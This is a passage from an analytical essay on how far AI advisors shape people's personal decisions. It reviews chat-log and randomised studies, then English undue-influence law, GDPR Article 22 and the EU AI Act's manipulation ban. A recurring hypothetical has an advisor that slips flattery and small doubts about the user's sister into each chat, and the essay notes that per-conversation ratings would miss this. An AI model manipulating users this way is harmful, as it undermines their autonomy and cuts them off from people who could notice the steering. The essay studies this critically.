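A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted users' messages into these eight roles or marked them as irrelevant. On a test sample, it agreed with one human expert 72 per cent of the time and with another 74 per cent of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

Cheng and colleagues first applied the method to two public collections, one of about 60,000 messages to ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024 and one of about 8,500 messages to various models from 2026. In both, people used the AI as an oracle more than 90 per cent of the time when they wanted to understand someone or judge right and wrong, and about 45 per cent of the time when they were choosing what to do. The higher figure may be less worrying than it sounds, because people also ask their friends questions like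 "Is she angry with me?" and hardly ever ask them for a range of possible interpretations.

The researchers then built a tool that let people analyse their own chat histories and share only the resulting labels. Fifty-two Americans donated labels for about 141,000 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The odds that a donor's personal question was an oracle request rose by 40 per cent a year, so if half of someone's personal questions were oracle requests one year, about 58 per cent would be the next. However, oracle requests did not rise significantly as a fraction of all messages. The number of oracle requests per person more than doubled each year, but much of that growth came from people using AI more for everything, since the total number of messages per person also more than doubled.

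Before seeing the analysis, donors ranked the roles they thought they used most. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role, and about six or seven would have done so by guessing at random among the eight. The mistakes tended to be flattering. As a group, donors ranked "decision-maker" third, though it was the most common role, and "deliberator" second, though it was the second least common.

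Some of this gap may arise because donors and the model understood the roles differently. Afterwards, 92 per cent of donors agreed that the analysis was accurate, but they had already been given an AI's description of themselves, and accepting it could be another way of treating an AI as an oracle. As with CoTrace's users, it would help to know how people react to made-up figures. Even so, a questionnaire about how Mara uses her advisor looks like a poor substitute for her log.

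Nineteen of the donors said they intended to use AI less as an oracle. One wrote, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" On their AI use in general, 23 said it was more than they wanted, 25 said it was about right and 4 wanted more. These answers bear more directly on Frankfurt's test than any AI share does, because they concern whether people want the habit they have. Someone who keeps asking and wishes she didn't resembles his unwilling addict. However, the donors had just read a report that embarrassed some of them, so they might answer differently in an ordinary week.

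An oracle request doesn't show what the person does with the answer. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's feelings about the result of a coin flip reflected what they already preferred, and they argue that oracles are most useful for revealing such preferences. Mara could ask "Should I take the job?", read "No", feel disappointed and realise that she wants to go. The answer to her oracle request would then affect her decision by showing her what she wants. A chatbot that gives a confident, personal answer with reasons may make this kind of realisation less likely than a coin does.

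The chatbot's behaviour can also affect how often people ask it for a verdict. Cheng and colleagues analysed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked to a chatbot that flattered them, one that contradicted them or one that did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4 per cent of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5 per cent to the contradicting one and 4.4 per cent to the third. The differences are small, but participants were assigned at random, so an operator can apparently change how readily people ask for verdicts. An AI share for one decision would normally leave out this effect, because it covers only the influence of the advice and not why Mara asked for it.

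### What people did with the advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked people what they had done with a chatbot's advice. In July 2025, the researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight randomly assigned groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, each with a chatbot given different instructions. A ninth group talked about hobbies.

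Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of people in the eight advice groups said they had followed the advice. The chatbot had also given suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5 per cent of that group said they had followed them.

Some of the three-quarters of people who said they followed the AI's advice may have done the same thing without it. Someone advised to go to bed earlier, for example, may already have been planning to. Every group talked to an AI, so the trial can't show how many people acted because of the advice; that would require a baseline of people who received no AI advice. The gap of 16 percentage points between the advice groups and the hobby group doesn't supply one, since it compares how often people acted on two different kinds of suggestion. People also reported their own behaviour, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

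Two other results suggest that the advice did have some influence. In half of the advice groups, the chatbot received personal details such as the participant's age and questionnaire answers. This raised the proportion who reported following its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. The researchers decided at random which participants' details the chatbot received, so the details caused this small increase. People were also more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, though one would expect the opposite if they were only reporting things they already meant to do. This result is a correlation, however.

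A better design would randomise the recommendation, as the experiments with planted errors did, but between two sensible options. If Mara's advisor could reasonably suggest either calling her future manager or visiting the city first, researchers could randomly assign people in her position to receive one suggestion or the other, then compare how many in each group made the call.

People said they had followed high-stakes advice more than 60 per cent of the time, and Luettgau and colleagues found no reliable difference between high and low stakes. They conclude that people don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. But they did not record whether anyone checked the advice, and people may have thought harder about high-stakes advice and still found it sound. Even without the filter that blocked harmful messages, less than 1 per cent of participants would have received one. On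 career problems like Mara's, 64.8 per cent followed the advice, compared with 73.0 per cent on health.

The researchers detected no lasting benefit from following the advice. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than those who did not, but the same was true of people who followed suggestions about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. In every group, about 6 to 8 per cent of people showed a clinically meaningful worsening of depression or anxiety.

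Other studies have found benefits under different conditions. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that talking to a chatbot improves how people feel at the time. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of the purpose-built well-being app Flourish, found that users felt more positive and less lonely over a semester. Neither conflicts with Luettgau and colleagues' result, which concerns the effect, two to three weeks later, of one conversation with a general chatbot.

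*Tailored to you* is closer in design, though not a replication. Its 992 participants talked to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. Their views of its competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. Taking the AI's advice could also affect how willing people said they were to ask others for advice. If Mara stopped asking her sister and her former colleague, she would lose the people most likely to notice that an advisor was steering her. But every group in this study used an AI, so it also lacks a baseline without one.

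None of these results settles whether people kept their autonomy, since a person can freely follow advice that does nothing for her mood.

### Compared with a share

Sharma and colleagues' measure of actual disempowerment can rank two decisions in the opposite order from an AI share. Suppose Mara works out almost everything herself and asks the advisor only whether she could keep her right to return to her old job. It wrongly says yes, and she accepts. Most of the measures that divide credit give the advisor a small share because it was one input among many, yet she has acted on a false belief about something that mattered to her. Checking Mara's advisor has a high share, but her beliefs are accurate and her action fits her values. The disempowerment measure therefore flags the first decision and not the second, but an assessor has to know the employer's rules to detect the mistake.

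Influence that builds up over many conversations is much harder to detect with these methods. Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately. If Steered Mara's advisor slips one compliment and one small doubt about her sister into each chat, every chat may be rated "none" or "mild". Only conversations rated "moderate" or "severe" were checked for actual disempowerment, so hers would never have been checked. The donated histories in Cheng and colleagues' study cover years, but each label applies to a single message. The labels could show that Mara asks for more verdicts than she did last spring, but not that the verdicts have changed what she wants. Luettgau and colleagues followed people for weeks, but only after a single conversation.

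Other people are also mostly missing from these records. Mara might ask the advisor what to do, spend the evening arguing about it with her sister, and make up her mind on a walk the next day. The log contains only her question and the answer. If she mentions her sister to the advisor, the log also contains her sister's view, but only as Mara described it that day. Estimating the advisor's share of the causes at least requires an assessor to list the sister as an input, even if nobody can say how much she contributed.

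The methods also differ in how much an assessor must know about Mara's values. Those that require the least are the easiest to apply, but they reveal the least about whether she governs herself. An assessor can count her requests for verdicts from the wording of her messages alone, and can learn whether she followed the advice by asking her. To rate the potential for disempowerment, the assessor must decide which of her choices involve values. To establish actual disempowerment of her judgements or actions, the assessor must know what her values are, and regret is the only evidence of them that a transcript is likely to contain.

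Researchers could get better evidence by asking people directly about their values, as Park and colleagues did with a questionnaire before showing anyone advice. They could ask Mara what matters most to her before she describes the offer to the advisor, then compare her answers with her decision. If she puts staying near her family first and then accepts a job abroad, they would have reason to ask what changed. As with first estimates, though, they would have to ask about her values before she had ever used the advisor.

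## Legal tests for a decision dominated by one advisor

Courts also lack a record of what someone would have wanted without an influence, yet they must decide, usually years later, whether a gift or contract stands. English judges use the doctrine of undue influence, which lets a person undo a transaction if someone else obtained her consent by unacceptable means.

### How the intention was produced

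The leading modern case is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which settled eight appeals about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. Following an 1807 judgment by Lord Eldon, Lord Nicholls said the main question is "how the intention was produced", not whether the person knew what she was doing. He thought it impossible to be much more precise, because people gain and use influence in too many ways. Earlier judges had spoken of trust, reliance, dependence and domination, but he accepted none of these as a complete test.

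*Allcard v Skinner* (1887) shows that a person can fully endorse a decision and still have grounds to undo it. Miss Allcard joined a religious sisterhood, took a vow of poverty and gave her property to the sisterhood's leader. According to *Equitable Undue Influence and Religion* (Ridge, 2024), the leader spent the income on welfare work in the slums and gained nothing personally. The trial judge ruled for the sisterhood, and The Spectator reported at the time that Allcard was unusually intelligent and had known exactly what she was doing.

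On appeal, Lord Justice Lindley agreed that she had submitted willingly, but he thought she could have recovered her property. The Court of Appeal's *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002) quotes his reasons. No independent person had told her that her vows had no legal force, or that she would not get the property back if she left. Lindley said nobody could know what she would have done if told. She lost only because she had waited too long to sue. Under Frankfurt's test, her gifts would have been free, since she was devoted to the life she had chosen. The appeal judges' approach is closer to Dworkin's procedural independence.

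A person can prove undue influence in two ways. She can prove actual influence directly, for example by showing that someone threatened or deceived her. Alternatively, she can rely on a presumption by proving two things:

- She placed trust and confidence in the other party, or the other party had gained ascendancy over her.
- The transaction calls for an explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in that relationship don't readily account for it.

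The other party must then produce evidence that the claimant decided freely. In some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the law presumes influence, and the claimant need not prove that she trusted the other party. The law does not presume it between spouses or between a user and a chatbot, so Mara would have to prove her trust.

The second condition is meant to prevent false alarms. Lord Nicholls said it would be absurd to presume undue influence whenever a child gives a parent a birthday present or a client agrees to pay a solicitor's reasonable fees. Trust is common and usually harmless, so courts presume undue influence only when trust is accompanied by an odd result. A transaction that is worse for the person who trusted needs a better explanation.

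All four Maras trust the advisor, but accepting a well-paid job abroad needs no special explanation, so the presumption would not arise for any of them. Steered Mara would have to prove directly that the operator had manipulated her. Her case would be much stronger if she had given the operator her savings. Even if she proved manipulation, she might not be able to undo the employment contract, because her employer did nothing wrong. In the bank cases, a wife could escape a mortgage only if the lender knew of the husband's conduct or should have checked for it.

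Judges disagree about what the presumption of undue influence is for. Lord Nicholls treats it as an inference about what probably happened. In *Annulment Funding Company Ltd v Cowey & Anor* (2010), the Court of Appeal likewise described direct evidence and the presumption as two ways of proving the same fact. But in *Allcard*, Lord Justice Cotton said that courts step in on grounds of public policy, to stop people abusing relationships of influence, even if nobody has done anything wrong. The disagreement matters to anyone testing a marker against court rulings, because a ruling for the claimant is evidence that someone overrode her judgement on Lord Nicholls's view, but on Cotton's it may show only that the other party failed to prove otherwise.

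### Advice from someone else

The usual way to rebut the presumption is to show that the person had independent advice. In *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar* (Privy Council, 1928), an elderly woman who could not read had given property in Singapore to the nephew who managed her affairs. A solicitor had explained the deed to her and satisfied himself that she understood it and was acting freely. Disinherited's *Fiduciary Relationships* notes that he had acted in good faith. The Privy Council still set the gift aside, because he had not found out that it was almost everything she owned and had not told her that she could leave the property to her nephew in a will instead.

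In *Hammond v Osborn*, a retired teacher in his seventies gave £297,005, nearly 92 per cent of his savings and investments, to a neighbour who had been looking after him. The trial judge found that the idea was entirely his and that he had been considering it for almost a year. But nobody had told him how much the gift came to, how little it would leave him, or that cashing in his investments would lead to a tax bill of almost £50,000. The Court of Appeal set the gift aside. Lord Justice Ward quoted a textbook on the general principle that "the problem is not lack of understanding but lack of independence."

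Good advice doesn't always free a person from someone else's influence. Lord Nicholls pointed out that a person may fully understand a large gift and still make it under another's influence, so the court has to ask whether the advice actually freed them.

Banks can apply the routine safeguard for loans to thousands of cases, but it mostly tests whether a wife understands the transaction, even though the underlying problem is whether she decides independently. According to Estates Gazette's summary of *Etridge*, her solicitor must normally try to make sure that she understands the transaction, but need not rule out undue influence or approve of her choice. Lord Bingham accepted that this procedure would virtually eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife about the facts, but would only reduce the risk that he had coerced her.

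A second source therefore matters for its quality, not its share of the decision. Suppose Mara spends 20 minutes with an employment lawyer, who asks about her mother and mentions that she could request a six-month trial posting. She thinks it over and accepts the permanent job anyway. The lawyer doesn't change her choice, and most measures would give the lawyer a small share, but the conversation is strong evidence that she decided for herself. Five approving votes from Moot would be much weaker evidence, since personas running on one model tend to make the same mistakes. Her sister's advice would be independent of the advisor, but her sister wants her to stay and may know nothing about employment contracts.

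### Whether the size of the influence matters

English courts do not require proof that the person would otherwise have decided differently. In *UCB v Williams* (2002), a husband led his wife to believe that a new mortgage on their home only changed their bank and added no risk. The trial judge found that she would have signed even without the deception. The Court of Appeal held that she could still set the mortgage aside as against her husband, because his fraud had deprived her of the chance to make a free and informed choice.

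Estates Gazette's *First Plus Financial Group plc v Hewett* reports a similar ruling from 2010. Mr Hewett persuaded his wife to remortgage their home to pay his credit card debts, while hiding an affair. She called it "a horrible choice", and the trial judge ruled against her because it was still her own choice. The appeal judges disagreed. Mr Justice Briggs said it was enough that her husband's abuse of trust was part of how he obtained her consent, whether or not she would have refused if she had known of the affair. To decide whether her husband should have told her about it, Briggs asked whether a solicitor advising her would have thought it relevant.

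These rulings fit the version of Mara's story in which a former colleague would have given her the same advice. The advisor's effect is zero in that case, but a court could still object to the way it persuaded her. Showing that the AI's share of the causes was small would be no defence either, because the "part of the process" standard sets no minimum percentage.

The percentage at issue in the UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025) was a share of a loan, not of a decision's causes. A couple borrowed £384,000, and the bank knew that £39,500 of it, about 10 per cent, was to pay off the man's own debts. The question was whether the bank should have checked that the woman had agreed freely. The Court of Appeal had looked at the loan as a whole, "as a matter of fact and degree", and decided that it was for the couple's joint purposes. The Supreme Court rejected this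 approach and held that a lender must follow the *Etridge* procedure whenever more than a trivial part of a couple's joint loan pays off one borrower's debts.

The court reasoned that the risk of someone being unduly influenced to guarantee a partner's debt does not shrink because the couple borrow more money together at the same time. It also wanted a rule that lenders could apply cheaply, without judging each relationship. The same logic could apply to safeguards for AI advice. It may be better to offer Mara a simple check whenever the operator stands to gain from her decision than to wait until the advisor's share of its causes passes some threshold.

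A measured share could still serve as evidence of trust or ascendancy. If a year of logs showed that Mara had followed nearly every recommendation, they would help her prove the first of the two conditions for the presumption. She would also need a transaction that calls for explanation, such as a large payment to the operator. If she had both, the operator would have to explain the transaction, which seems fair because it holds the advisor's instructions and Mara does not. Lindley gave a similar reason for the presumption, that influence often operates in circumstances that make direct proof impossible. If Mara had checked the recommendations before following them, the logs would look the same, but her notebook would help the operator show that she had decided freely.

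### Credit scores that settle a bank's decision

European data protection law has a phrase that sounds more like a test for a large share of a decision's causes. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a case in which a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the woman her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

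Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. The court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Its reasoning had three steps:

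1. The regulation uses "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. SCHUFA produced the score automatically.
3. The score significantly affected the applicant because, according to the German court, a bank that received a low score refused the loan in almost all cases.

The court also wanted to ensure that someone would have to explain the score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, and the bank could not because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

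A decision can "draw strongly" on a score even when the score's share is low. Suppose 100 people apply for loans. Twenty have low scores, and the bank refuses all of them. It also refuses half of the other 80 for reasons unrelated to their scores. A low score therefore guarantees refusal, which is the kind of evidence the court relied on. But Douer and Meyer's entropy formula gives the score a share of only 18 per cent, because the score leaves the outcomes of the other 80 applications completely uncertain. The formula averages over all applicants, while the legal test concerns what happens to the people whom the score harms.

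The ruling soon affected other uses of AI. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that on the day of the judgment, the city's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for others. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract after an automated credit check. The EU court held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. An acceptable explanation might tell her how far the result would have changed with different data. This is a counterfactual about one person, and it doesn't require working out how much each cause contributed.

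In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would list the situations in which fully automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. It would not change how strongly a lender must draw on a score before the score counts as an automated decision. The proposal has no legal effect unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

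The United Kingdom rewrote its test in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, the extent to which the decision was reached by profiling, which means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics. The word "extent" implies something measurable, but the Act sets no threshold. A bank could show how often its staff override an automated system's recommendations, but a low rate might only mean that the system is accurate. It would be more informative to know whether staff read the applications and have the authority to decide differently.

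All these rules protect the person a decision is about, not the person who makes it. If a bank clerk approves every automated refusal without reading it, a refused applicant may have a claim against the bank, but the clerk has none, even if the clerk contributed little to the decision. If the employer had used AI to reject Mara, she might have had a right to human review, but the rules don't cover her decision to accept the job, because she made it herself.

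One could argue that Mara is in the position of both the loan applicant and the bank in SCHUFA, since the advisor processes her personal data and she draws strongly on its recommendation. The recommendation would then itself be a decision about her. This argument seems weak because Mara can ignore the advisor, whereas the loan applicant had no say in how the bank used the score. It would be stronger if the advisor could also accept the job on her behalf.

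### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act does protect people who make their own decisions. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, its first bans have applied since 2 February 2025. One of them, in Article 5(1)(a), covers an AI system if:

- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
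- people therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken; and
- the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition is a but-for test, which the English courts refused to require in *Williams* and *Hewett*. The two bodies of law could therefore reach opposite results about Steered Mara. If she would have taken the job without the flattery and the planted doubts about her sister, the AI Act's ban would not cover her decision, but an English court could still find that the operator had abused her trust. English law can also set aside a transaction that did the person no harm, though Lord Nicholls thought such cases unlikely to arise. The ban would not cover Mara's decision if the job was likely to suit her and did no serious damage to her family. The remedies also differ, because the Act penalises the operator and does not cancel contracts.

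The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) require a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm. They also exempt "lawful persuasion", which Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes as persuasion that is transparent and respects individual autonomy. One example of manipulation in the guidelines is dark patterns, which are designs that trick or pressure users into a choice.

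The influence of Mara's advisor would presumably count as lawful persuasion, however large its share of the causes of her decision. But a researcher can't use the exemption to define autonomy, because applying it requires already knowing whether the advisor respected her autonomy. Measuring the advisor's share would not help to decide that, because an honest argument and a deceptive one can influence Mara equally.

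The ban's third condition requires evidence of an effect, which a randomised experiment can supply. In Rahman and colleagues' study, tailoring an AI's arguments to people's personal details raised the proportion who changed their investment rankings from 35.0 to 59.2 per cent. This difference of 24.2 percentage points means that at least 41 per cent of the people in the tailored group who changed their rankings would not have done so without the tailoring. The true figure could be higher, since tailoring may have put off some people whom the plain arguments would have persuaded.

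A result like this would be good evidence against the operator if a regulator judged such tailoring manipulative and likely to cause significant harm, because the ban also covers distorting the behaviour of a group. It would be less useful to a participant who had to show that the tailoring probably changed her own ranking, since 41 per cent is less than an even chance. Mara would have the same difficulty if she relied on an experiment with other users, so she would also need evidence from her own conversations.
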